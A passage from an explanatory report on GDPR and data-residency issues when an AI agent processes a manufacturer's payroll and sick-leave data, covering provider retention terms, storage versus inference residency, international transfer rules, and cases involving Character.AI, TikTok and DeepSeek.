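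OpenAI has applied its rule for the API since 1 March 2023. The clerk's choice of account can therefore matter more than the choice of model. If the company blocks agents and the clerk uses a personal Gemini account instead, the sick leave records may fall under the weakest terms in the table.

A provider's staff may be able to read stored content even if the provider is barred from training on it. In 2025, Google told users of the Gemini app that human reviewers read some chats, and it kept reviewed chats for up to three years even if the user deleted them. That year, Microsoft's terms for OpenAI models on its Azure cloud allowed authorised employees to review flagged prompts, unless Microsoft had approved the customer for an exemption.

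Anthropic says that, by default, none of its employees can read the conversations it retains from covered models. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled procedure, for instance after an automated flag, and the system records each access in a log the reviewers cannot alter. Eligible customers can add their own encryption keys and receive logs of access to their data.

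### The contract under Article 28

For business use, Article 28 of the GDPR requires the controller and the processor to put some of these promises into a binding written contract. The manufacturer is the controller because it decides why and how to use its employees' data, and a provider that handles the data on its behalf is a processor. The processor may be a different company from the one that made the model. Anthropic is the processor for its own API, but Amazon is the processor for Claude on Amazon Bedrock, and Google is the processor for the version of Claude that Google manages.

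Under the contract, the processor may handle personal data only on the controller's documented instructions, unless EU or national law requires otherwise. However, a provider that searches payroll pages for abuse to protect its own services is arguably deciding for itself why it uses the data, and under Article 28, a processor that does this counts as a controller for that use. The manufacturer should check whether the contract includes abuse monitoring in the documented instructions or lets the provider do it for its own purposes.

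Everyone the processor authorises to handle the data must have a duty of confidentiality. The processor needs the controller's written authorisation before it engages a subprocessor, such as a cloud company that supplies the servers. If the authorisation is general, the processor must tell the controller about changes to its subprocessors so that the controller can object. The processor must impose the same data protection duties on the subprocessor and remains liable if the subprocessor fails to meet them.

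The processor must also give the controller the information needed to verify compliance, and allow audits and inspections. When the service ends, it must delete or return the data, as the controller chooses, unless EU or national law requires it to keep a copy. Under Article 33, a processor must report a personal data breach to the controller without undue delay. The controller normally has 72 hours from learning of the breach to notify the regulator.

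The manufacturer can check part of this itself. It can read the list of subprocessors, follow the announced changes and look up its retention setting. It can also test that setting by sending a request to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic's API rejects if the organisation has not enabled the required storage. A rejection confirms that this storage is off, but does not prove that Anthropic holds none of the manufacturer's data.

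Customers cannot see from outside whether the provider deleted a log entry on day 30 or whether an employee opened it on day 12. An auditor with access to the provider's systems can test deletion routines and access logs. Large providers usually offer customers an outside auditor's report instead of letting them inspect the systems themselves, and the report typically covers a sample of controls over a past period. Customers who control the storage can use their own logs to check when the provider's software read a file. Breach notices require the most trust because the provider has to discover the breach and then admit it.

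### Character.AI's bankruptcy

A provider may also go out of business while it still holds its users' conversations. Character.AI, a consumer service for chatting with invented characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* reports that the company had stored every exchange on its servers. The company planned to sell all or most of its assets.

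The US Justice Department's bankruptcy supervisor and a group of states asked the court to appoint a privacy ombudsman to advise on whether and how Character.AI could sell user data. The company argued that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer. The judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). In early November, Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the company's 48-page draft contract included none of the nine conditions set by 39 states and Washington, D.C.

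Later that month, the attorneys general of 41 states and Washington, D.C. objected to the auction. Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that the auction covered more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of which belonged to minors. The chats included conversations about self-harm and eating disorders with characters that posed as therapists or physicians. They came with users' profiles, IP addresses and, for some users, risk scores that the company had assigned.

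The attorneys general pointed to the privacy policy's statement "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration" and said that the buyer would not have to follow that policy or honour requests to delete data. Rijo (2026) explains in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the sale also depended on a court order moving the chats without users' further consent.

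On 2 December, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed in November, as the winner. It bid over $32 million in cash and other consideration. Character.AI said that user data would move with the platform, except for the accounts and data of users under 18. The court still had to approve the sale, and *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) gave the hearing dates as 7 and 8 December.

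The manufacturer would have stronger rights than these users, because its Article 28 contract would entitle it to have its data deleted or returned. A provider that deletes requests after 30 days would also have far less to sell. But if the manufacturer had used a hosted agent and never deleted the sessions, the failed provider could still hold the transcript of every pay run.

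## Where the model runs and where copies are stored

A provider that promises to keep data in Europe may be promising only to store it there. Storage residency refers to where saved copies, such as chat histories and uploaded files, are kept. The model can run on machines in a different country, and the location of those machines is called inference residency.

Suppose a developer has chosen global routing in Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that offers models from several companies, and the manufacturer's software sends the March absences to Bedrock in Frankfurt. Frankfurt is then what AWS's *Unlocking AI flexibility in Europe* calls the source region (a region is a group of data centres in one area). Bedrock picks a destination region, such as Ohio, and sends the encrypted prompt there over AWS's own network. A server in Ohio decrypts it, runs the model and returns the answer to Frankfurt.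 Stored data remains in the source region, according to AWS's *Securing Amazon Bedrock cross-Region inference*. An auditor who checked only the disks would therefore find every record in Germany and miss that a server in Ohio had held the names and absences in memory.

The prompt cache doesn't fit well under either inference or storage, because it is a copy that OpenAI keeps on the machines that run the model. The copy is therefore presumably wherever the inference took place.

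### OpenAI's steps from storage to inference

OpenAI's *Introducing data residency in Europe* (5 February 2025) used "data residency" for two different arrangements. Developers could create a new API project with Europe as its region, and OpenAI would handle the project's requests there without storing them. New workspaces in ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, the versions for companies and universities, got only storage in Europe. A server on another continent could therefore generate the replies in a ChatGPT conversation stored in Europe.

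On 27 October 2025, OpenAI extended data storage to nine more countries: the UK, the US, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, India and the United Arab Emirates. It promoted the wider choice a month later in *Expanding data residency access to business customers worldwide*. VentureBeat's *OpenAI now lets enterprises choose where to host their data* noted that the offer covered only data at rest and that OpenAI's documentation limited inference residency to the US. That limit probably applied to ChatGPT and not the API, because OpenAI had offered European processing in the API since February.

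OpenAI added European inference for ChatGPT on 16 January 2026, so eligible customers of ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and the healthcare version could have the model run on GPUs, the processors that do most of its arithmetic, in either the US or Europe. The United Arab Emirates became the third such region, according to Middle East AI News' *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users*. In late August 2026, OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* still listed only these three regions for inference, but ten for storage. A customer in the UK or Japan could store its conversations in its own country but had no commitment about where the model ran. Customers in the Emirates could use only GPT-5.2, an older model.

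OpenAI defines "Europe" as Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), so it may process the German payroll page in any of these countries. Inference residency requires storage in the same region. OpenAI offers this storage to new Enterprise and Edu customers, so a manufacturer that has used ChatGPT for years may not have it. Its administrators can look up the configured regions in the workspace settings but cannot change them there.

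### Global, zone or single region

Cloud customers can choose how wide an area the provider may route their requests across. A wider area gives the provider more machines to use when demand peaks, so it often comes with higher usage limits or lower prices.

| Service | Starting point | Narrower options | Extra cost of the narrower options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | Any Azure region | A zone such as the EU; a single region | Zone: 10%. Single region: 100% for reserved capacity (December 2024) |
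| Amazon Bedrock | Set by the model ID in each request | A geography such as the EU; a single region | 10% for Claude Opus 4.7, for either option |
| Claude on Google Cloud | The customer picks a global or regional endpoint | A regional endpoint | Varies |
| Anthropic's API | Any available geography | US only | 10% |

Microsoft describes global deployment on Azure as a common starting point. It has the highest initial traffic limits and gets new models first. Data at rest stays in the geography the customer chooses, but prompts may go to any Azure region. Deployment in the EU zone instead keeps prompts within nine countries as of May 2026, including Norway and Switzerland, which are outside the EU. Microsoft may add other regions in its EU Data Boundary to the zone without notice.

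Azure's single-region option has fewer models and may have less capacity. Prompts may also leave the chosen region. Timewell, a Japanese company, quotes newer Microsoft wording under which prompts may move between regions in the same geography for operational purposes. The Azure prices in the table come from the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2024) and may have changed since.

Routing requests across regions does not guarantee that the service will keep working during an outage. Microsoft warns that if the primary region of a standard global or zone deployment fails, the interruption affects all traffic first routed there. A company can rule out global routing with a policy that stops its developers from creating global deployments.

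A Bedrock request tied to one region may hit quotas or limits at peak times, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports Global Cross-Region inference for Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4* (2025). Routing requests across regions handles these peaks in demand. AWS adds no surcharge for this routing and bills at the source region's rates, but AWS's *Regional availability by models* notes that global routing is cheaper for some models. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* lists Claude Opus 4.7 at $5 per million input tokens with global routing and $5.50 within one region or geography.

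Developers select a geography on Bedrock by putting a prefix such as "us." before the model's name. AWS's *Supported Regions and models for inference profiles* warns customers with residency requirements not to rely on this prefix alone, because the possible destinations can vary by source region. These customers should instead request the list of destinations from every source region they plan to use.

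Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* describes two kinds of endpoint, the address to which software sends its requests, for Claude on Google Cloud. A global endpoint routes each request to a region with free capacity, at no extra charge. A regional endpoint keeps storage and processing in the chosen region, so it cannot use capacity elsewhere when that region is full. The version of Claude that Google operates is available in European regions, while the version that Anthropic operates on Google Cloud has the same two settings as Anthropic's API, global and US.

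That API has no European setting. According to Anthropic's *Data residency*, inference runs in any available geography by default, or only in the US for 10% more. Data can be stored only in the US, and some related processing, such as converting images between formats, is also available only there. A screenshot of the HR portal may therefore pass through the US even if the model that reads it runs in Europe. A German manufacturer that wants a commitment that Claude will run in Europe has to buy it through another company.

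### Microsoft's EU Data Boundary and Claude in Copilot

One such company is Microsoft, which offers Claude in Copilot, the AI assistant built into Word, Excel and its other office programs. Microsoft promises to store and process data from these programs within the EU and the European Free Trade Association (EFTA), which consists of Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland. Eligible customers get this promise, called the EU Data Boundary, in their contracts at no extra charge. Microsoft's Lamanna (2026) writes in *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* that it goes beyond what the law requires.

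When Microsoft first offered Claude in Copilot in September 2025, neither the boundary nor Microsoft's contracts applied to it. *Microsoft Use of Anthropic AI Models Creates Concerns for Tenants* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) quotes Microsoft's warning that Anthropic processed the data outside all Microsoft-managed environments, under Anthropic's terms.

In January 2026, Microsoft made Anthropic a subprocessor. This brought Claude under Microsoft's data protection contract but left it outside the EU Data Boundary, so Microsoft kept it off by default in the EU, EFTA and the UK. According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), customer data sent to Claude went from Azure to Anthropic's servers in Amazon or Google data centres, mainly in the US.

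Microsoft then relaxed the boundary with a setting called flex routing, which allows it to run Copilot's models in the US, Canada or Australia when European demand peaks. Stored data stays in Europe, except for limited pseudonymised data (with codes in place of direct identifiers). schneider.im's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flex Routing* gives 17 April 2026 as the start date. The setting is on by default for customers who joined after 25 March 2026. For earlier customers the default varies, and it may be off for large businesses and public bodies. If an administrator switches it off, inference stays inside the boundary even at peak times.

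A second change followed on 4 May. itelio's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default* reproduces Microsoft's notice that Claude would become the default in these programs, with processing outside the boundary. Microsoft again told older customers to check which default applied to them. A payroll clerk who asked Copilot about the spreadsheet in Excel could now send its contents out of Europe even though no one at the company had chosen Claude.

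On 5 November 2026, Lamanna announced that Claude in Copilot would move into the EU Data Boundary by the end of the year. At the time, administrators in the EU and EFTA still had to turn on Claude for general use in Copilot. Nine days later, Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026) reported that Microsoft would turn it on for everyone on 9 December unless an administrator had decided otherwise. According to erik365.blog's *Microsoft Claude Models Move to EU Data Boundary in 2026* (2026), companies that allow Claude only in the office programs will also switch to the setting for all users unless they choose another.

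As of 5 December 2026, the default changes in four days, and the move into the boundary is due to start this month. An administrator who needs European processing should confirm that the move has reached the company's account before letting staff use Claude. They should check flex routing separately, because Lamanna's announcement does not exempt Claude from it. Lamanna also does not say whether Microsoft or Anthropic will operate the European servers, which affects whose staff could read the servers' memory.

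The boundary does not cover the UK, where Microsoft will also turn Claude on by default on 9 December. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December* that Anthropic will process British customers' data in the US.

Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 and similar models that require Anthropic to store data remain off by default everywhere. If a company enables them, Microsoft's customer agreement does not cover the data Anthropic stores, according to Microsoft documentation quoted by Topedia Blog.

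### What can leave the region when the model call does not

OpenAI's inference residency covers work on GPUs. Ordinary processors outside the region may do other work, which OpenAI says includes extracting text from uploaded PDF and Word files. This exception is significant for the payroll task because a sick note saved as a PDF may contain a doctor's name and the dates of an illness, and the extraction program has to read the whole note before the European model receives any text.

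Web searches can also carry information out. If a model on Azure uses Microsoft's Bing search tools, customer data will flow outside the customer's compliance and geographic boundary, according to Microsoft's terms. An agent that looks up the clinic named on a sick note gives the search service the clinic's name, though not necessarily the employee's.

Connectors, which link a model to services such as Slack or Google Drive, have a similar effect. As Anthropic's *Enable US-only inference for your organization* explains, the connected service processes data on its own infrastructure, and the inference setting does not control where that is. For connected services, OpenAI refers customers to the outside company's residency terms.

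Telemetry, the data a provider collects about how its service runs, usually reveals less. OpenAI's residency commitments don't cover account details, billing data, usage statistics or logs without content. Such records may show that the clerk used ChatGPT at 9:14 on a certain day, but not what was on the payroll page.

It is less clear whether the residency terms of OpenAI and Anthropic cover safety classifiers, because neither company's terms mention them. OpenAI's commitment probably covers a classifier that reads the conversation on a GPU, but not one that runs on a CPU. Anthropic's US-only setting covers background work such as writing conversation titles, which suggests that it covers classifiers too.

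Failover, the switch to other machines when some fail or fill up, crosses a border only if the routing setting allows it. Support staff can be abroad even when every machine is in the region. Microsoft has staff reach systems inside its boundary through virtual desktops, which display what is on a remote computer. It prohibits bulk transfers out of the boundary and limits the addresses these desktops can reach. Such rules make it hard to copy a payroll archive, but a technician in another country can still read what is on the screen. (Whether the GDPR counts this as a transfer is a separate question.)

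### The payroll task, component by component

Suppose the manufacturer has a ChatGPT Enterprise workspace with storage and inference in Europe. The clerk has connected the mailbox to ChatGPT, opens the HR portal in a browser on the laptop, and uploads sick notes as PDFs. Web search is on.

| Component | Place of processing | Place of storage | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser showing the HR portal | The clerk's laptop in Germany | The laptop | The manufacturer can check |
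| Model reading the page | GPUs in the European Economic Area or Switzerland | Conversation and backups in Europe | OpenAI's commitment; the settings show the region |
| Text extraction from a sick note | Possibly outside Europe | File in Europe; temporary copies possibly outside | OpenAI names this exception |
| Login, routing and analytics | Possibly outside Europe | Account data and usage statistics possibly outside | OpenAI names these exceptions |
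| Web search | The search company's servers | Under the search company's terms | That company's contract |
| Connected mailbox | The mail host's servers | Under the mail host's terms | That company's contract |
| Safety classifiers | Probably Europe if on GPUs, otherwise unknown | Unknown | No specific commitment |
| OpenAI's support staff | Unknown | Unknown | No commitment in the residency terms |

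If the clerk used OpenAI's remote browser instead, the manufacturer would also need to ask where the browser's cookies and login sessions are stored. OpenAI's residency commitments cover only a list of features, which includes conversations, files and ChatGPT's memory but not browser sessions. OpenAI says new features are not covered until it adds them to the list.

The manufacturer's evidence for where the model runs is a contractual promise and a line on a settings page, and neither shows where a particular request ran. Each response from Anthropic's API includes a field with the geography in which inference took place. The manufacturer could log that field for every step of the pay run and look for exceptions, but it would still be relying on the provider's report, since the model's answer looks the same wherever the model ran.

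The manufacturer can close some of the gaps itself. An administrator can switch off web search and the mailbox connection, and a program on the clerk's laptop can extract the text from the sick notes before anything is uploaded. The text then goes to ChatGPT as part of the conversation, which OpenAI has promised to process on European GPUs and store in Europe.

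## How the GDPR treats sending page content abroad

The GDPR allows a "transfer" of personal data to a third country (one outside the European Economic Area) only under the conditions in its Chapter V. The regulation does not define "transfer", and courts have rarely ruled on what counts as one. The manufacturer must therefore rely mainly on the regulators' interpretation, a three-part test in the EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2021 on the Interplay between the application of Article 3* (2023). The regulators who would investigate the manufacturer helped write the test, though it does not bind the courts.

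### When sending a page counts as a transfer

A transfer takes place if all three of these conditions hold:

1. The GDPR applies to what the exporter, a controller or processor, is doing with the data.
2. The exporter sends the data to a different controller or processor, the importer, or makes it available to the importer in some other way.
3. The importer is in a third country, whether or not the GDPR also applies to it.

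An exporter can make data available without copying it, for example by opening an account for someone, widening an existing account's rights or sharing the password to a file. But for a transfer, the importer must be a separate party. In one of the EDPB's examples, an employee of a Polish company opens its database from his laptop on a business trip abroad. This is not a transfer, because the employee is part of the company. The payroll clerk could likewise open the HR portal from a hotel in Istanbul without making a transfer.

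If the agent sends the page to a US company's server in the United States, that is clearly a transfer under the test. The EDPB's matching example is an Austrian company that gives its employees' data to a processor in a third country. Many customers instead sign with a provider's European subsidiary, which passes the data to its US parent. The subsidiary is then the exporter, but the customer remains responsible and could also be liable. Passing the data to the parent still counts as a transfer within the same corporate group, because the EDPB treats a subsidiary and its parent as separate parties if each acts as a controller or processor.

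Suppose instead that the subsidiary runs the model in Frankfurt and nobody outside the EU, including the parent, can access the data. The manufacturer makes no transfer by using this service, even if the subsidiary is subject to a foreign law that applies beyond that country's borders. If the subsidiary obeys a foreign authority's request for a payroll page, that disclosure is a transfer. If the disclosure also breaks the manufacturer's instructions, the subsidiary becomes a controller for it.

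The manufacturer has to consider this possibility before it signs, because Article 28 allows it to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees. According to the legal news site JD Supra, Germany's data protection authorities hold that a European subsidiary does not qualify as a processor without additional safeguards if foreign law or practice would force it to handle data in breach of EU law. The authorities expect the customer to assess this in each case and document the result.

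Using the Frankfurt service still involves a transfer if engineers abroad access the data. The EDPB gives the example of a company in a third country that opens data stored in the EU to provide support. Displaying the data on a screen is enough, so the virtual desktops that Microsoft's support staff use do not avoid a transfer if a separate company outside the area employs the technician. Because granting access rights makes data available, an engineer's standing permission to log in may well count as a transfer even if the engineer never uses it.

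| Arrangement | Transfer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer sends pages to a provider in the US | Yes | A separate company in a third country receives them |
| A European subsidiary passes pages to its US parent | Yes, with the subsidiary as exporter | The parent is a separate company |
| The subsidiary runs the model in Frankfurt and nobody abroad has access | No | The recipient is in the EU |
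| The same, but the parent's engineers in the US can log in | Yes | Remote access makes the data available |
| The same, and the subsidiary gives a page to a US authority | Yes, for that disclosure | The data leaves on the authority's request |
| The clerk opens the portal on a trip abroad, without an agent | No | The clerk is part of the manufacturer |

The test depends on who receives the data as well as where, which can produce odd results. Chapter V does not apply if a European cloud company routes a request from Frankfurt to Ohio and owns and operates both sites itself, because the data stays within one company. Chapter V does apply if a separate US company in the same group operates the Ohio site. In both cases, the payroll page sits in the memory of the same kind of server, and a US authority might be able to reach it. The EDPB acknowledges this problem and says that a controller may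 have to take extensive security measures, or decide not to go ahead, even when no transfer takes place.

Some transfers may still happen when settings keep the model in Europe. OpenAI's residency commitments, for example, do not cover account details or usage statistics. The clerk's name and email address are personal data, so if a US company receives them, the manufacturer still needs a lawful way to transfer them.

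### The lawful routes

An exporter must first check whether the European Commission has adopted an adequacy decision for the destination, before considering other grounds for the transfer. An adequacy decision is a finding that the country protects personal data to a level essentially equivalent to the EU's. If the Commission has adopted one, data can go there without further safeguards. Switzerland has such a decision, so the manufacturer has no extra work to do because OpenAI includes Switzerland in "Europe". Norway belongs to the European Economic Area, so sending data there does not count as a transfer under the GDPR.

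For the United States, the decision covers only companies that have joined the EU-US Data Privacy Framework by publicly committing to a set of privacy principles. The framework had over 3,700 participants in November 2026, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026). Before a payroll task, the manufacturer should check the public list of participants, which shows whether a company's certification is active and whether it covers human resources data.

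Without an adequacy decision, the exporter needs one of the safeguards in Article 46. Exporters usually choose standard contractual clauses, which the Commission wrote and the parties may not weaken. The current clauses date from June 2021 and have separate versions for different pairs of parties, such as a controller and its processor. Binding corporate rules, another option, work only within a corporate group, so they can help a provider's subsidiary but not the manufacturer.

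Because a contract cannot bind a foreign government, the parties must also document an assessment under section 14 of whether the destination's laws and practices would prevent the importer from keeping its promises, as the National Law Review explains. They need to establish what data the importer receives and in what form, which authorities could demand it, and whether those powers go beyond what EU law accepts. If they do, the exporter must add measures that compensate for this or stop the transfer. Section 15 lists the steps the importer must take when an authority requests data.

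For an agent, this assessment depends almost entirely on the foreign law. Encryption cannot make up for weak legal protection, because the model has to read the payroll page unencrypted. If the assessment finds the authorities' powers excessive, the manufacturer has few other safeguards to add.

The last route is Article 49, which allows transfers in specific situations, such as when the person has explicitly consented, or when the transfer is necessary for a contract with that person or for a legal claim. The EDPB interprets these exceptions narrowly, and several of them suit only occasional transfers, whereas an agent that takes 20 steps per task and completes ten tasks in a morning sends page content 200 times. Consent is also a poor basis in payroll, because employees may not feel free to refuse their employer, and if someone withdraws consent, their data would have to be kept off every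 page the agent opens.

An adequacy decision best suits an agent that continuously sends page content abroad, because it covers any number of requests without separate paperwork. Standard clauses also work, since the parties sign them once and can describe the transfer in an annex as continuous. The law firm WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* advises companies that rely on the framework to maintain an alternative, such as the clauses. If a court struck down the framework, an agent without a second legal basis would be making unlawful transfers within seconds.

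### TikTok and DeepSeek

In May 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined TikTok €530 million, the largest fine so far over remote access. Of this, €485 million was for letting staff in China open European users' data without adequate protection, and €45 million was for failing to tell users enough about it. TikTok had relied on standard contractual clauses. Its own assessment had found that Chinese laws, including those on counter-espionage and terrorism, differed materially from EU standards, but the regulator concluded that TikTok had not shown that the data still had equivalent protection. It ordered TikTok to suspend the transfers if it did not comply within six months. TikTok appealed.

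During the inquiry, TikTok told the regulator that it did not store European users' data on servers in China. In April 2025, it corrected this, saying it had discovered in February that some data had been stored there. The regulator opened a second inquiry that July. Customers who rely on a provider's account of where it keeps copies take a risk, because the provider itself may be wrong.

The same issue would arise if a provider stored the payroll data in Frankfurt but had engineers on call in a country without an adequacy decision. The provider would need a separate assessment for each such country. The manufacturer should therefore ask which countries staff can log in from, as well as where the servers are.

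In January 2025, Italy's data protection regulator ordered the Chinese AI company DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, after the company responded to its questions by saying that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. In May, Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to meet the conditions for transferring data to China or withdraw its chatbot app from German app stores. DeepSeek did neither, and in June Kamp reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content, leaving the two companies to decide whether to remove it. This was easier than collecting a fine because DeepSeek had no office in the EU.

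These cases concern people who used the app themselves. Under the EDPB's test, someone who types their own data into a foreign app makes no transfer, because there is no exporter. DeepSeek can still make a transfer if it offers its service to people in Germany, which brings it under the GDPR, and then passes their data to separate companies in China.

A business customer's position is simpler and worse because the customer itself would be exporting the data. If the manufacturer connected its agent to DeepSeek's hosted model, its employees' data would go to China, which has no adequacy decision. The manufacturer would therefore need standard clauses and an assessment of the same Chinese laws that caused TikTok's difficulties. This objection applies only to the hosted service. DeepSeek publishes its models' parameters, so the manufacturer could run one on its own servers without sending DeepSeek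 any payroll pages.

### The EU-US framework in court

The Data Privacy Framework is the third arrangement of its kind. The EU's Court of Justice struck down the first two after complaints by Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner. *The European Commission’s Rejection of Latombe* (Nash, 2025) describes the first, Safe Harbor, as relying on companies' own declarations and leaving US surveillance powers untouched. The court invalidated it in 2015. The second, Privacy Shield, added an ombudsperson for complaints about surveillance. In its July 2020 Schrems II judgment, the court found that the ombudsperson was not independent and could not bind the intelligence agencies, and that US law still allowed disproportionate access to Europeans' data.

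The court gave companies no transition period in 2020. It left standard contractual clauses valid but required exporters to check whether the destination country's law undermines them, so the current clauses include that check.

To meet these objections, President Biden issued Executive Order 14086, which limits signals intelligence to what is necessary and proportionate. The order also led to a new Data Protection Review Court. The court is part of the executive branch rather than the judiciary, but its decisions bind the intelligence agencies. The Commission adopted its adequacy decision in July 2023.

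Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. He argued that the review court was not independent, that the framework allowed bulk collection of data without prior authorisation, and that US law did too little to keep data secure and protect people from automated decisions. On 3 September 2025, the General Court rejected all these arguments.

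To assess the review court's independence, the judges relied on the rules for appointing its members and on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a bipartisan US agency that the Attorney General must consult on appointments. They held that Schrems II did not require authorisation before bulk collection and that review afterwards could be enough. According to Nash, they also found that the GDPR often still applies to automated decisions about transferred data, and that US laws on credit, housing and employment cover many of the other decisions.

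The General Court considered only the situation in July 2023, which weakens the ruling's support for the framework. In early 2025, President Trump dismissed the oversight board's three Democratic members, which left it without a quorum. Nash also points out that a president can revoke the executive order at any time. However, the court rejected Latombe's arguments on their merits, and defenders can fairly say that it examined the new safeguards in detail and found them sufficient.

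Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice on 31 October 2025. WilmerHale notes that this court has been more sceptical of US surveillance than the General Court. Latombe could still lose without a ruling on the framework, because the General Court never settled whether he was entitled to bring the case. The appeal was undecided as of 19 November 2026, when Duball reported on it.

A US ruling has since given critics a second reason to challenge the framework. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the US Supreme Court upheld the president's removal of Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), without cause. The FTC enforces the promises that companies make under the framework. LawFuel's *US Supreme Court FTC Ruling Raises Fresh Threat to EU–US Data Transfers* (2026) reports that Schrems's organisation, noyb, argues that the FTC may no longer be independent enough to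 satisfy EU law. In July, the EDPB asked the European Commission to review the framework. The EDPB's chair, Anu Talus, pointed out that the framework refers explicitly to the FTC's independence and to limits on the president's power to remove commissioners.

US and EU officials defended the framework at a conference in November. Alex Greenstein, who directs it at the US Department of Commerce, said the FTC can still enforce companies' commitments and must do so. A complaint reaches the FTC only after the company, an independent complaints body and binding arbitration have had a chance to resolve it. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission said the ruling mainly concerns the framework's commercial side, not government access to data, and does not affect the other transfer routes.

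Greenstein makes a good case that little has changed in practice. But the critics' argument is about the legal guarantee, and the Court of Justice objected to the Privacy Shield ombudsperson partly because nothing protected that official from dismissal. The comparison is imperfect, since the ombudsperson dealt with surveillance and the FTC deals with companies. Critics could still extend the argument to the review court, whose members are protected from removal by executive branch rules. The FTC commissioners' protection came from an act of Congress and still failed.

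The Latombe appeal is unlikely to settle this, since *Slaughter* came three years after the decision under review. Schrems told the IAPP in August that his lawyers were drafting a new challenge based partly on *Slaughter*, but he had not filed it by mid-November.

Klingvall's distinction matters to the manufacturer because standard clauses are its fallback. The limits in the executive order apply to data from the EU whichever route an exporter uses, so a typical assessment of US law relies on them. If the Court of Justice annulled the framework only because of the FTC, the clauses would remain usable, but if it found the surveillance safeguards inadequate, exporters that rely on the clauses would lose much of their argument too.

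### Duties that apply without a transfer

If the manufacturer moved everything to a European provider, Chapter V would no longer apply, but the rest of the GDPR would. Purpose limitation allows a company to use data only for the purpose for which it was collected, or a compatible one. Data minimisation limits the company to the data that purpose requires. The clerk's agent risks breaking these rules when it reads the absences of all forty employees to check one, or remembers a detail from the March pay run and brings it up when the clerk plans the summer rota.

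Some of the data also belongs to the special categories in Article 9, such as health data, which companies may not process unless an exception applies. The Court of Justice interpreted health data broadly in a 2003 case about a Swedish parish volunteer who wrote on her website that a colleague had injured her foot and was on half-time for medical reasons. Dates of sick leave probably qualify too. An exception for duties under employment law lets the manufacturer use them to calculate sick pay, but the calculation probably doesn't require sending the provider an employee's description of a slipped disc.

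Article 35 requires an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk. The assessment must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary, and set out the risks and the measures against them. Guidelines endorsed by the EDPB list nine signs of high risk and recommend an assessment in most cases where two are present. The payroll agent shows at least three: sensitive data, people in a weak position relative to the company, and new technology. This assessment is separate from the one required by the standard clauses, which covers foreign law.

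Two regulators have explained how such duties apply to agents. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published a short commentary in January 2026, and Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published guidance on 18 February. According to Pliauškaitė (2026), in *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, the AEPD was the first European authority to issue such detailed guidance. The ICO warned that companies may define an agent's purpose too broadly so that it can handle open-ended tasks. "Help with office work" would be too broad, while "reconcile recorded absences with this month's pay" gives the manufacturer a standard for deciding which pages the agent may open.

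Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, considers an agent a technical means of processing with no legal responsibility of its own, according to the law firm Covington's blog Inside Privacy. The company that deploys the agent and decides its purpose remains the controller, however independently the agent acts. The company therefore cannot excuse an unnecessary disclosure by saying nobody told the agent to make it.

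If the manufacturer's agent finds a sick note in Polish and sends it to a translation service nobody at the company has heard of, in a third country, the manufacturer has exported health data, probably without a contract or any of the Chapter V routes. The AEPD tells controllers to check whether an agent sends personal data to third parties and whether contracts and technical controls cover this. Contracts alone cannot cover these transfers if the agent chooses its own tools, so the manufacturer would need to limit the agent to a list of approved tools.

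The AEPD also wants rules for what an agent stores in each of its short-term context, long-term memory and technical logs, why, and for how long. Storing data "just in case" can breach both purpose limitation and minimisation. An agent that serves payroll and recruitment should keep separate memories for the two. Otherwise, a manager who asks about a vacancy might learn about an applicant's earlier illness. Employees' rights to see, correct and delete their data can extend to these memories and logs. This makes it harder for a company to record every step for its auditors, since each log also copies the payroll pages.

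According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the AEPD's other measures include restricting which folders and services the agent can open, labelling data that is suitable for it, and using software that blocks sensitive data from leaving. People should approve sensitive actions and have the training and authority to refuse them. In the payroll task, however, approval would do little to protect confidentiality, because the agent sends the page to the provider before it proposes an action. Restricting access takes effect before the page is sent. For example, an HR portal account that shows only names, dates and absence codes would keep the diagnoses out of the request.

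### Replacing names with codes

The AEPD also recommends pseudonymisation. The manufacturer could replace each employee's name with a code such as "E-17" before the agent sends the page, and keep the list matching codes to names in Germany. The provider might then receive no personal data, at least from its own point of view.

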